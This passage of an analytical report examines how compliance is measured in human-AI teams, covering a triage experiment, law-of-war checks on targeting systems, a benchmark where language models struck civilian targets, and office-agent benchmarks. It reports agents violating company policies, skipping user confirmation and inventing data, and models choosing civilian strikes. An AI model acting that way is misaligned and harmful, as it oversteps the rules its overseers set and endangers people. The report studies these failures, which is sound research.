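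The cut-off for intensive care is strict. Without stated preferences, a severely ill patient of 50 with average fitness scores exactly 3.0 and gets an intensive-care bed. A patient of 65 who is otherwise the same scores 2.9 and goes to the ward, even if all three beds are empty. In the 2021 version the cut-off was 2.5, so a patient with some unfavourable characteristics could still get a bed. Van den Bosch and colleagues give denying intensive care to a severely ill patient as an example of a possible violation, so their agent may have broken the guidelines for some patients while beds were still free.

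### One nurse's rulings

An ambulance nurse with more than 20 years' experience provided the reference judgement. He studied the same guidelines as the participants and knew that code black was in force. For each of the 64 patient cards, he then judged whether each of the three placements complied, and he had to explain his judgements. The session took three hours including breaks, or just under a minute for each of the 192 judgements.

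With 21 participants, four rounds and 16 patients per round, the researchers had up to 1,344 decisions to compare with his rulings.

The nurse ruled in advance, so he did not know how many beds were free when a team made its decision. Placing a patient on the ward could therefore count as a breach even if three sicker people already had the intensive-care beds.

### What the check found

Compliance, which was 54 per cent overall, was lowest when people worked alone and highest when they divided the patients with the agent. The advice round came between the two. The autonomous agent did not differ significantly from people working alone. (The paper gives the rates for the separate conditions only in a chart.)

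The researchers also used a model of the patients' health to estimate how many would be alive a day later. They designed the model to give plausible results and don't claim it is medically valid. The table compares the conditions in pairs. The t value is the average difference between two conditions divided by its standard error, and with 21 participants a value above about 2.09 is significant by the usual standard.

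| Comparison | t for compliance | t for survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Alone and advice | 3.15 | 7.1 |
| Alone and divided | 5.58 | 2.26 |
| Alone and autonomous | 1.57 (not significant) | 2.03 (not significant) |
| Advice and divided | 3.31 | 2.81 |
| Advice and autonomous | 2.76 | 8.60 |
| Divided and autonomous | 8.37 | 4.94 |

Van den Bosch and colleagues report that the advice and divided rounds had the most survivors. They don't say which of the two had more, but the t values are consistent only with advice having more. The condition with the best compliance with the rules was therefore not the one in which the most simulated patients survived.

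Some of these differences are no longer significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Making six comparisons increases the probability of a significant result by chance, so the correction raises the threshold to about 2.9. The advantage of advice over the autonomous agent in compliance (2.76) and over divided patients in survival (2.81) are both below it. Compliance in the divided round remains significantly higher than in all three other conditions.

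The average health of the survivors also differed between conditions, but that figure is hard to interpret because a team that loses its weakest patients can end up with healthier survivors than a team that saves them.

Participants rated their own control about equally in all four conditions, so the compliance rate showed differences that the questionnaire did not. They reported a lower moral load when the agent decided everything. Measured compliance with their personal values stayed close to zero throughout, probably because the method for identifying those values was unsuitable.

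### How much of the 54 per cent is the shortage

Van den Bosch and colleagues attribute the low rate to the bed shortage they deliberately created. The shortage is a plausible cause, but how much of the low rate it explains depends on how many decisions could have complied.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that in one round the nurse ruled that the only compliant choice was intensive care for 7 of the 16 patients, the ward for 5 and home for 4. With three intensive-care beds, at least four of the seven must go elsewhere, so at most 12 decisions can comply. A participant who made 9 compliant decisions would have a compliance rate of 56 per cent, but would have achieved 75 per cent of the maximum possible.

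When every patient has exactly one compliant placement, the ceiling is:

attainable = min(I, 3) + min(W, 6) + H

I, W and H are the numbers of patients who belong in intensive care, on the ward and at home. The formula assumes that nobody leaves a bed during the round. If the nurse accepted two placements for some patients, a computer can find the ceiling by searching the possible allocations. The nurse ruled on every placement, so the researchers could have calculated the ceiling, but they report compliance only as a share of all decisions.

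Reaching the ceiling isn't necessarily good medicine, as two ways of handling the same invented round show:

| | Intensive care | Ward | Home | Compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps ward beds for ward patients | 3 of the 7 | 1 of the 7 and all 5 ward patients | 3 of the 7 and all 4 home patients | 12 of 16 |
| Gives ward beds to the sickest | 3 of the 7 | 4 of the 7 and 2 of the 5 ward patients | 3 of the 5 ward patients and all 4 home patients | 9 of 16 |

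To get all 12, a participant has to send home three patients who need intensive care, so that less sick patients can have the ward beds. A participant who gives those three the ward beds instead gets 9. A doctor would probably prefer the second arrangement, but a yes-or-no ruling counts the ward and home as equally wrong for a patient who belongs in intensive care. An assessor could avoid this by having the expert rank the three placements for each patient.

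The ceiling also matters for comparing the team designs, because each condition had its own patients. The researchers made the four sets similar, but small differences between them could have a large effect on the compliance rate. If another round had five patients who belonged in intensive care instead of seven, its ceiling would be 14. A participant who again achieved 75 per cent of the attainable total would have a compliance rate of about 66 per cent instead of 56, even though the team had worked equally well.

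### Relaxing a rule for one patient to help the rest

Van den Bosch and colleagues describe participants who broke the guidelines on purpose. For example, suppose one intensive-care bed is left when a severely ill but fairly fit woman arrives. Under the guidelines, she should get the bed. The participant thinks she may survive on the ward and expects worse cases to come, so they send her to the ward and keep the bed empty. An hour later, a man arrives who would die without the bed.

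According to the researchers, participants who looked ahead in this way achieved higher compliance for the group as a whole. The strategy could well save lives, but it is hard to see how it could raise the compliance rate as they measured it. Whether the woman or the man gets the bed, that patient's placement complies and the other's does not, because one bed can make only one decision compliant unless a patient leaves it during the round. If nobody in worse condition arrives, the participant has given up a compliant decision without gaining another.

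The strategy fits the instruction to do good for as many people as possible, and it may help to explain why the advice round had more survivors but lower compliance than the divided round. However, the researchers acknowledge that their design cannot show whether participants used the strategy or whether it worked. The trace could provide some evidence. If a severely ill patient went to the ward while an intensive-care bed was free, the shortage did not force that decision. The participant may have been saving the bed or made a mistake, and asking about the decision straight after the round would help to show which.

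The researchers suggest that experts could instead judge each decision in its context. An expert who saw the empty bed and the crowded waiting room could accept the woman's placement. But this method could also excuse the consequences of earlier mistakes. If a participant had filled all three intensive-care beds with moderately ill patients, an expert would have to accept sending every later severely ill patient to the ward, since no intensive-care bed was free. To avoid this, the expert would need to treat the three earlier decisions as the cause of the later ones.

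### What else could explain the ranking

Van den Bosch and colleagues conclude that teams comply best when the human has the final word, either on every patient or through the division of the work. But in their baseline condition, people who worked alone had the final word on all 16 patients and had the lowest compliance. Human control by itself therefore can't explain why the advised and divided teams complied better.

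Agent support could explain the improvement, but so could practice. Every participant did the first round alone and placed 16 patients before working with an agent. They had learned the controls beforehand but had not practised triage. The random order of the other three rounds keeps practice from biasing the comparisons between agent designs, but not the comparisons with the first round. A second round alone at the end would have shown how much people improve without an agent.

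The autonomous agent did worse than the other two designs. Practice can't explain the difference, since the agent did not learn from round to round. Van den Bosch and colleagues attribute it to the participants' lack of influence during the task. But this agent also followed the participant's stated values, which replaced the guidelines' values on age and profession. If a participant gave priority to older patients, the agent would depart from a rule favouring younger ones. Its low compliance may therefore have come from its instructions rather than its autonomy. To test the effect of autonomy alone, the researchers would have needed an autonomous agent that used only the guidelines' values.

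The agent also used the participant's values in the divided round, which had the highest compliance. Perhaps people corrected for those values when they decided the close cases, or perhaps the agent's patients were easy cases in which the values made no difference. Separate compliance rates for the agent's patients and the person's would help distinguish these explanations.

The autonomous rounds also provide less independent evidence than 21 participants would suggest. The same formula sorted the same 16 patients in every round, and only the stated values varied. The scores for compliance with personal values suggest how alike these rounds were: their standard deviation was 0.11, against 0.40 to 0.98 in the other conditions. When results vary so little between participants, even a modest difference produces a large t value. The t of 8.37 between the divided and autonomous rounds is good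 evidence that the difference would recur with new participants and the same patients, but little evidence of what would happen with other patients.

Relying on a single expert creates a related risk because each card appeared in only one condition. If the nurse misjudged a placement that all 21 participants chose, the error would change only that condition's compliance rate, by one sixteenth, or about 6 percentage points. With one expert, the study also has no measure of agreement, such as kappa, to suggest how often this happened. Using each set of patients in every condition, with different participants, would have spread such errors evenly and removed the problem of unequal ceilings.

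The researchers warn that the sample was small and that people with triage experience might control the agents better. Experienced staff would probably also comply more often when working alone, so an agent could help them less. But experience may not protect them from bad advice, because the professionals in the 2021 study readily gave up their own choices for those of ten laypeople.

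## Checking against rules of engagement and the law of war

In the triage experiment, one set of guidelines covered every patient. But when a military team uses force, the assessor has to check the act against both the law of war and the team's rules of engagement.

The law of war, also called the law of armed conflict or international humanitarian law, consists of treaties and custom. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes it as a system of prohibitions and permissions. Soldiers must not target civilians. They may attack enemy forces, but they don't have to attack every lawful target. Rules of engagement narrow these permissions for a particular mission. For example, a government may forbid its aircraft to attack a bridge that its own army will need next week, even though the law would allow the attack. A government cannot use rules of engagement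 to authorise what the law prohibits.

Self-defence is a separate ground for using force, and rules of engagement generally leave soldiers free to defend themselves against an actual or imminent attack.

The International Institute of Humanitarian Law wrote the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* to help officers draft such rules. It lists rules for the drafter to choose from, such as one that prohibits warning shots and another that permits them. Other rules, such as those on entering a specified area or using force to protect specified property, have details for the drafter to fill in. The handbook also notes that rules of engagement are orders in some countries and guidance in others, so the same breach could have different consequences for two members of a coalition.

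Suppose a drafter has chosen a rule that permits fire only on people who show hostile intent:

| Case | Law of war | Rule of engagement | Self-defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy soldiers are asleep in their barracks | Permits an attack | Prohibits an attack | Does not apply |
| An enemy soldier aims a rifle at the team | Permits an attack | Permits fire | Applies |
| A farmer takes the team for thieves and aims a shotgun at them | Protects him from attack unless he is taking a direct part in the fighting | Permits fire | Applies if he is about to shoot |

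An attack on the sleeping soldiers would breach the team's orders but not the law of war. The 50 m limit in the drone team's R1 is also only an order, because the law of war sets no minimum height for flying over civilians. To judge a shot at the farmer, the assessor needs to know what the team believed he was about to do and whether it fired in self-defence. The trace should therefore include the team's grounds for using force.

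### Distinction and proportionality

The principle of distinction requires armed forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage. A railway bridge that carries ammunition to the front can meet both conditions, then meet neither after the front moves. Soldiers often call such a bridge "dual-use", but under the law an object either is a military objective or is not. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) cites the US Department of Defense's manual on this point.

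An assessor can count breaches of distinction, since each attack was either directed at a lawful target or not, but the facts are hard to establish. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) gives the example of software that identifies threats by how people move. It may flag a civilian with a disability because the training data included nobody who walks like him. If the log contains only the label "threat", the attack will look lawful to the assessor.

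The principle of proportionality prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Compliance with this principle is much harder to measure, because planners can estimate civilian harm in deaths and injuries, but the advantage of destroying a command post has no such unit, and the treaty doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other. The test also depends on what the attackers expected, so a strike that killed nobody because an apartment building was empty may still have been disproportionate if the planners expected the building to be full.

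The US military has counted expected civilian deaths separately from military advantage. Its "non-combatant casualty value" is the number of civilian deaths that planners expect from a strike. According to Drinkall, who relies on a scholar's synthesis of leaked documents and testimony, the Secretary of Defense or the President had to approve a strike during the 2003 invasion of Iraq if its value reached 30. An assessor can easily check whether a strike with a value of 40 had that approval, but this only checks procedure. An attack expected to kill 20 civilians to destroy one empty truck would be plainly excessive, even though it fell below the threshold.

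Shereshevsky and his co-author Yuval Shany suggest a stricter rule for strikes that use AI decision support, under which a strike would be presumed illegal if the civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold. Another option is to allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Either change would make proportionality easier to check, although the second would require a definition of "high-value". Shereshevsky also warns that the defending side might respond to the threshold by placing more of its forces among civilians for protection.

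Without a threshold, the assessor depends on experts, and their judgments may vary with things other than harm and advantage. Roblyer (2009) asked military officers and civilian defence staff whether they would support planned attacks. They were more willing to support an attack when the target was more valuable and the expected civilian casualties were lower, as the principle requires. But some of their decisions also depended on whether they were winning or losing the conflict. Experts who judge the same strike should therefore at least receive the same account of how the war was going.

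### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed a program that applies both bodies of rules to an armed robot. His "ethical governor" examines each lethal action that the robot's planning software proposes before the robot can carry it out. It takes prohibitions from the law of war and obligations from the rules of engagement, and combines them as follows:

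permission to fire = (the action violates no prohibition) and (at least one obligation calls for it)

Suppose that a robot's orders oblige it to attack rocket launchers inside a marked zone and that its prohibitions protect cemeteries:

| Proposed attack | Violates a prohibition | An obligation calls for it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A launcher in an open field inside the zone | No | Yes | May fire |
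| A launcher in a cemetery inside the zone | Yes | Yes | Holds fire |
| An enemy truck outside the zone | No | No | Holds fire |

The truck example shows how the governor differs from ordinary deontic logic, which permits anything that no rule forbids. The governor also requires a positive reason to fire, so the robot holds its fire when the rules of engagement don't cover a case, which is a sensible default for lethal force.

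It is less convincing to call the rules of engagement obligations, because most of them authorise force without requiring it. Shereshevsky makes the same point about the law of war. A soldier who is permitted to attack a launcher can choose not to because she has a bad feeling about the house next door. If a programmer encodes that permission as an obligation, the robot has to attack unless someone has also written a prohibition that covers the house.

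In Arkin's design, the robot deals with proportionality by comparing the available weapons and firing positions. It looks for the combination that is likely to destroy the target with the least expected harm to civilians, and holds fire if even that harm exceeds the limit for a target of that military importance. Whoever set those limits has therefore already weighed civilian lives against military advantage. An assessor can check whether the robot stayed within the limits, but needs a legal expert to judge whether they were right.

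The operator can override the governor and take responsibility for doing so. The trace should include every override, because the team can break the law even when the robot's program works correctly. The governor depends on correct information about the target. If the robot's sensors miss the gravestones in a cemetery, the governor will not apply the prohibition on firing there.

### The Naval Postgraduate School's ontology

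In *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022) check the whole mission plan before the robot sets out. They built their system at the US Naval Postgraduate School and modelled the robot's control on a ship's crew. The lowest level carries out single commands such as "left rudder 30 degrees", and the middle level performs tasks such as searching an area. The top level does the work of the ship's commander, and most of the ethical rules apply there.

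A mission is a chart of goals with arrows between them. Each goal can have up to three arrows leading out of it, one for success, one for final failure, and one for when the robot is about to violate an ethical constraint. If the drone from the earlier examples has to search a street, success could lead to photographing a house and failure to flying home. If the drone finds that it would have to fly low over civilians, the constraint arrow could lead to asking the leader. Brutzman and colleagues keep the constraint arrow separate from the failure arrow because the two situations often require different next steps.

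They then translate the mission into an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a mission and the relations between them. It includes which goals each vehicle can carry out and which constraints it can recognise. With this information, a reasoning program can try to prove three things:

- The vehicles are capable of completing their goals.
- No possible course of the mission violates a constraint.
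- At least one possible course achieves the goals.

The last proof is necessary because a drone that never takes off doesn't violate any constraints. Constraints can also require the robot to consult a human commander before it uses lethal force, which makes the commander's decision part of the plan.

These proofs depend on assumptions that the ontology cannot test. It can record that a drone recognises civilians, but it doesn't describe how the drone does so or what signs indicate that a violation is near. Brutzman and colleagues leave those details to text and diagrams for developers and commanders. An engineer could add "disproportionate attack" to the constraints and state that the drone recognises it, and the proof would succeed even if nobody had explained how a drone could weigh lives against military advantage. The researchers also assume that the mission plan has already resolved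 any conflicts between ethical priorities.

The ontology language, OWL, causes its own problems because it treats missing information as unknown rather than false. If every drone must have a supervisor and the plan names none, the program may infer that an unnamed supervisor exists. OWL also allows two names to refer to one thing. If a mission can have only one commander and the plan names two, the program may conclude that they are the same person. An assessor would want an error message in both cases. Brutzman and colleagues are exploring another language, SHACL, to avoid these unexpected inferences.

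### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery was a human-agent team in the sense used here, because the Patriot's computer classifies the objects its radar detects and its operators decide whether to fire.

According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of its inquiry, the Patriot battery's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Its radar track was heading towards the battery, and the aircraft did not respond to the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft. The crew fired in self-defence.

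The inquiry examined the rules of engagement and the computer's criteria for a hostile missile, as well as the crew's action. It found that the rules were not robust enough to stop a crew from engaging a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified. The criteria were also too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of those that Iraq was likely to have. An assessor who compared only the crew's action with the rules might have recorded it as compliant, because the object met the criteria and the rules let the crew defend themselves against a hostile missile.

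The inquiry also found that the operators had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and that their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so they had a poorer picture of the surrounding airspace. The inquiry thought the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed too. An investigator who examined only the crew's decision to fire would have missed most of these causes, and the rules and criteria would have stayed the same for the next battery.

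Crews can also wrongly reject correct information from a computer, so teaching them to distrust it would not have been a general solution. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe how the crew of the USS Vincennes made this mistake when they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

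### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, a US drone strike killed ten civilians, including an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and several children. US forces had followed Ahmadi's car and believed it was part of an imminent Islamic State attack. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and found no violation of law, including the law of war. He attributed the deaths to execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns.

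Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. Once the people watching the car suspected an attack, ordinary errands could look like preparations for one. In his review, Said found that a child was visible in the video shortly before the strike, but he thought the child was easy to miss in real time.

The finding that the strike was lawful depends on judging the attackers by what they reasonably believed at the time. They intended to attack a military target, so Ahmadi's civilian status does not by itself prove a breach of distinction. The harder question is whether they took enough precautions. Additional Protocol I requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own policy also requires feasible precautions. If better communication or a sceptical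 colleague would have revealed the mistake, a critic can argue that the team failed to take a feasible precaution. Said's recommendations included measures against confirmation bias, better information sharing, and a review of how strike teams check for civilians.

People interpreted the Kabul video themselves, so the case doesn't show how well soldiers work with AI. But if software had labelled the car a threat at the start, an investigator would also need to find out what people later ignored or reinterpreted because of the label.

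### Soldiers with an AI adviser

The US military reportedly made extensive use of Maven, an AI system, to speed up targeting in its 2026 war against Iran, according to Kahn and colleagues. Many legal scholars worry that people will simply approve what such systems recommend. Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested this in *Black Box Warfare* (2026) with a replica of a targeting system in military use. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

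Participants were more willing to approve a strike when human officers supplied the intelligence than when the AI system did, especially if the strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky reports that more detailed information eliminated this gap and that he and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias. He also stresses that this was a single study with clear limitations.

The study measured how much people relied on the AI, not whether they complied with the law of war. It tested people with a simulated adviser, so it covers part of a team's work, but the published summaries include no ruling on which strikes were lawful. Refusing a strike does not normally breach the law of war, so only approvals of unlawful strikes would count against the team. If the strikes with high collateral damage were the most likely to be disproportionate, distrust of the AI may have prevented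 some breaches. If the added information then closed the gap by leading people to approve more of the AI's recommendations, it could have brought those breaches back. To find out, the researchers could have asked legal experts to rule on every strike in advance, as the nurse did for the triage patients.

Approval rates also need to be read alongside the number of recommendations. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human process that finds 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. If the team approved every target and 5 per cent of the strikes were unlawful in both cases, the compliance rate would be 95 per cent for both, but there would be 5 unlawful strikes a year with the human process and more than 900 with the AI system.

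Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Each participant had to identify ten aircraft as friendly or hostile within 7 or 10 seconds. In most trials, a human analyst or an algorithm then gave advice, which was sometimes wrong, and the participant could change the answer. For the easier trials, in which participants could verify the answer themselves, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the probability of following the algorithm's wrong advice. It was 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

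The cadets were also better at the task, correctly identifying 77 per cent of the aircraft in practice, compared with 52 per cent for the public, which is close to guessing. The model adjusts for this difference, but it can't show whether military training caused the remaining difference between the groups. The public were sampled in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were far more familiar.

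Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets rejected correct advice from the algorithm in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. These figures probably overstate distrust. The 236 cadets each had five easy trials, and about four in nine of all trials came with AI advice, which gives around 524 easy trials with advice. The analysis includes 516 trials, so it seems to cover nearly all of these, including those in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept a correct answer after the algorithm confirmed it would then count as having rejected correct advice.

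This experiment also measured reliance, not compliance. Participants worked with a simulated adviser, but they only labelled aircraft and had no rule about when to fire. Misidentifying an aircraft can lead to a breach, as the Tornado case shows, but that depends on what the rules allow the team to do with the label.

### The Australian shooting experiment

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues measured compliance with an order to open fire only after positive identification of hostile intent. In 2024 they asked 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy to protect a patrol with a remote-controlled gun. Each officer watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, and decided whether to shoot.

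In one series of clips, the stranger wore civilian or military clothes and held a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or a woman held a gun or a phone. Some clips had simulated AI labels, some of which were wrong. The researchers scored each decision as correct or incorrect under the law of war and the rules of engagement.

Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference. The participants knew the labels could be wrong, so they may have ignored them. The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. In the sharper version of the first series, the estimated effect of correct labels was 0.00 with a standard error of 0.21. That is compatible with anything from a drop of about a third in the odds of a correct decision to a rise of about half.

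What the stranger held made a much larger difference. The published estimates for the same clips are an intercept of 0.84 and an effect of 1.72, added for a rifle and subtracted for a camera. If they come from an ordinary logit model, which converts such sums into probabilities, they imply the following:

- **Rifle:** 0.84 + 1.72 = 2.56, or a correct decision about 93 per cent of the time.
- **Camera:** 0.84 − 1.72 = −0.88, or a correct decision about 29 per cent of the time.

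On this reading, the trainees would have shot the person with the camera about seven times in ten. That is a serious compliance problem, and it is easy to overlook beside the finding that labels had no effect. In the second series, the estimates imply that more than 90 per cent of decisions were correct even when the stranger held a phone, so the problem may have been specific to the camera or to how the stranger approached.

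The score also combines two kinds of error. Shooting the person with the camera breaches the order to fire only on hostile intent. Failing to shoot a person who aims a rifle at the patrol may leave colleagues unprotected, but it does not breach the law of war, which permits the shot but does not require it. A compliance check should report the two errors separately, because a trainee who never fired would get every rifle clip wrong without breaking any prohibition.

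Dobos and colleagues tested people who were shown mock AI labels, which is closer to testing a team than testing people or AI alone. However, the participants could not question or correct the software, and each made decisions alone.

### Language models that choose targets

Drinkall's benchmark tested models without people. In each simulation, a single language model played six fictional nations in an air conflict for 14 turns. Each nation could take three actions per turn from a list of 30, which included diplomacy, cyber operations and 15 kinds of military strike. Five kinds were on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models.

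The benchmark has four measures. Two of them use a "simulated non-combatant casualty value", or SNCV, which is an estimate of the civilian deaths from each kind of strike. Drinkall based the estimates on three historical attacks of each kind, and they range from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The table applies the measures to an invented simulation with one strike each on a bridge (5), a railway station (30), a hospital (210) and a weapons factory (no value):

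| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian Target Rate | Average number of civilian strikes per simulation | 1 |
| Dual-use Target Rate | Average number of dual-use strikes per simulation | 2 |
| Mean SNCV | Average value of all civilian and dual-use strikes | (5 + 30 + 210) / 3 ≈ 82 |
| Max SNCV | Highest value in each simulation, averaged over simulations | 210 |

The Civilian Target Rate measures compliance with the principle of distinction. Complying is easier than in a real war because the list of actions already separates civilian targets from military ones, so the model doesn't have to work out whether a building is a hospital. A higher Dual-use Target Rate does not indicate a breach, because such strikes may be lawful.

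The casualty measures can't show whether a strike was proportionate, because they leave out military advantage. They also count strikes on military targets as causing no civilian deaths, even if the target is a weapons factory among houses. The mean can be misleading too. If the model in the example attacked five more bridges, its Mean SNCV would fall from about 82 to 34, although more civilians would die.

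All three models attacked civilian targets:

| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | 66.7% | About a third | 16.7% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

The percentages in the first row are shares of simulations, each with up to 252 actions. Civilian strikes made up about 1.4 per cent of LLaMA-3.1's actions and 0.4 per cent of Gemini-2.5's. The simulation is the better unit because lawful actions do not make up for an attack on a refugee camp. Gemini-2.5 attacked civilian targets in 5 of its 30 simulations, but averaged more than five such strikes in each of those. The same model played both sides, so one explanation is that a nation hit by such a strike is more likely to retaliate in kind.

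Strikes also became more harmful as the conflicts went on. The mean SNCV across all models rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test that stopped after one decision would not have shown this increase.

Drinkall acknowledges that the design may have encouraged violence, since half of the available actions were strikes. Newer models have superseded all three. The study had no human players, so it can't show whether officers would have done better in the same game. It also can't show how often a team using one of these models would break the law. Drinkall notes that the law of war binds people, not software, so a civilian strike in the benchmark is a proposal that a commander would still have to approve. To measure the team's compliance, researchers would have to let officers approve or reject the proposed strikes and record which ones they stopped.

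## Checking AI agents that work for people in offices and software teams

Someone in an office may give an AI agent a task in the morning and read its report in the afternoon. In between, the agent works alone with the company's files, mail and payment tools, and nobody approves each step as a commander would approve a strike. The rules for this work come from several sources, which differ in who can make an exception:

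| Rule | Example | Who can make an exception |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy | A large payment needs two signatures | Whoever the policy names, such as the finance director |
| Professional code | An engineer approves software only with good grounds for believing it safe | Nobody in the company |
| Data-protection law | A company uses customers' addresses only for the purpose it collected them for | Sometimes the customer, by consenting |
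| Authorised scope of a task | A security tester probes only the servers on a list | The owner of the servers |

The last column omits the person who sets the task. A clerk who tells an agent to send a payment today cannot waive the second signature, so an agent that treats the instruction as permission to skip it puts the team in breach. Professional codes are also difficult to apply because an agent belongs to no profession. If an agent writes a program and an engineer approves it, the engineer's professional code applies to the approval, and the assessor needs evidence of what the engineer checked.

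Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, rank the rules by where they come from. The organisation's policies come first, then the user's standing preferences, then the instructions for the task. They restrict the agent at each moment to this set of actions:

H = {a : a is possible now and satisfies P_org, P_user and P_task}

The three Ps are the three layers of rules. Suppose an employee asks for a public code repository, but company policy requires new repositories to be private. No way of creating the repository satisfies both, so H contains none, even though the ranking is meant to settle such conflicts. The agent needs an extra step in which it drops the task instruction, and then the user's preference if necessary, until it can act. It would then create a private repository and should tell the employee why.

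### Norms and commitments in a software team

*Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (Dam, Mahala and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical team in 2035 in which a few people work with tens or hundreds of agents that write and test code. The paper proposes governing the team through explicit norms (obligations, prohibitions and permissions). Each norm has a subject, an object, an antecedent and a consequent, much like the work agreements that van Diggelen and colleagues proposed for drones and soldiers. For example, when the coding agent finishes a piece of work, the testing agent must test it for privacy leaks.

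Each agent would check itself against the norms at three points:

- **Goals:** a coding agent rejects or revises a goal that involves storing users' input in breach of a privacy rule.
- **Plans:** it discards a plan that writes a secret access key into the program, and chooses another.
- **Actions:** if misconfigured software logs users' internet addresses, the agent notices and removes them.

The last check limits the damage but comes after the breach. An assessor should still record the breach, as with the drone that flew too low and climbed back in time.

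Members of the team also make commitments to each other. C(x, y, r, u) means that x promises y to bring about u if r happens. Two of the paper's examples concern a pull request, which is a proposed change to the team's code:

- C(TestingAgent, CodingAgent, pull request submitted, test results available)
- C(TeamLead, CodingAgent, pull request submitted, review within 24 hours)

The first has no deadline, so a monitor could never report it as broken. The second is a language model's translation of a remark by the human team lead, who promises to review the request in the next 24 hours. If the lead says this at noon about a request made at 9 a.m., the formal version may count from the request and set the deadline three hours too early. Whoever made the promise should confirm the translation before being held to it.

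The order of the names can also cause errors. A commitment names the member who owes the duty first. The privacy norm names the coding agent first, as the subject, and the testing agent second, as the object, although the testing agent has to do the work. A program that read both in the same order would wrongly attribute a missing test to the coding agent.

When someone breaks a commitment, the system would automatically create a new one, such as passing the work to a human reviewer. This would get the work done but wouldn't settle who is responsible for the failure. As Lou, Lu and colleagues point out in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (2025), an AI teammate cannot be entirely responsible for its decisions, so any duty an agent owes should also have a named person who is accountable for it.

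The scheme is still mostly a design. By 2025, Dam and colleagues had built the core of a single agent, which combines a language model with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. They had not yet built the norms for several agents or the commitments between people and agents, nor tested these with professional developers, so they had no compliance rates to report.

### Counting only the tasks that broke no rule

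Benchmarks for office agents used to score only whether the agent finished its task. Levy and colleagues attached 3,057 rules to 375 tasks in three web applications, which manage code, an online shop and customer records. The agents received the rules again at every step. Their main measure is "completion under policy", or CuP:

CuP = (1/T) Σ C_t × [V_t = 0]

T is the number of tasks. C_t is 1 if the agent finished task t and 0 if it did not, and V_t is the number of violations. The bracket equals 1 if there were none and 0 otherwise. The researchers tested three agents, all built on GPT-4o, so the results are now mainly of historical interest:

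| Agent | Finished | Finished without a violation | Share of finished tasks without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentWorkflowMemory | 34% | 20% | 59% |
| WorkArena-Legacy | 26% | 15% | 58% |
| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% | 80% |
| Average | 24.3% | 15.0% | 62% |

WebVoyager looks the most compliant in the last column, but Levy and colleagues explain that it seldom got far enough for the rules to matter. A low CuP is also ambiguous, because an agent that refuses every task and an agent that breaks a rule in every task both score zero. An assessor of compliance therefore also needs the violations, which the researchers report separately for each type of rule. In most violations, the agent failed to ask the user before an important step, or it improvised or invented data.

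CuP fell from 18.2 per cent for tasks with one rule to 7.1 per cent for tasks with five or more, although the completion rate hardly changed. Levy and colleagues conclude that agents cope badly with several rules at once, but the fall could simply reflect the greater number of rules they can break. If agents finish 24.3 per cent of tasks regardless of the number of rules, they keep a single rule in 75 per cent of finished tasks (18.2 / 24.3). With five independent rules, they would keep all five in 0.75⁵, or 24 per cent, of finished tasks, giving a CuP of about 6 per cent. The agents may therefore have kept each rule about as often as before. Even so, an employer with dozens of rules would see very few tasks finished without a violation.

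The scoring was generous because a task counted if any of three attempts succeeded, even if the other two went badly. When the researchers required all three attempts to succeed without a violation, the best agent did so on 5 per cent of tasks.

A program played the human role in the team and approved every request for confirmation. The benchmark can therefore show whether an agent asked, but not whether it would have accepted a refusal or whether a busy employee would have agreed too readily.

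### Rules in a document and rules in the instruction

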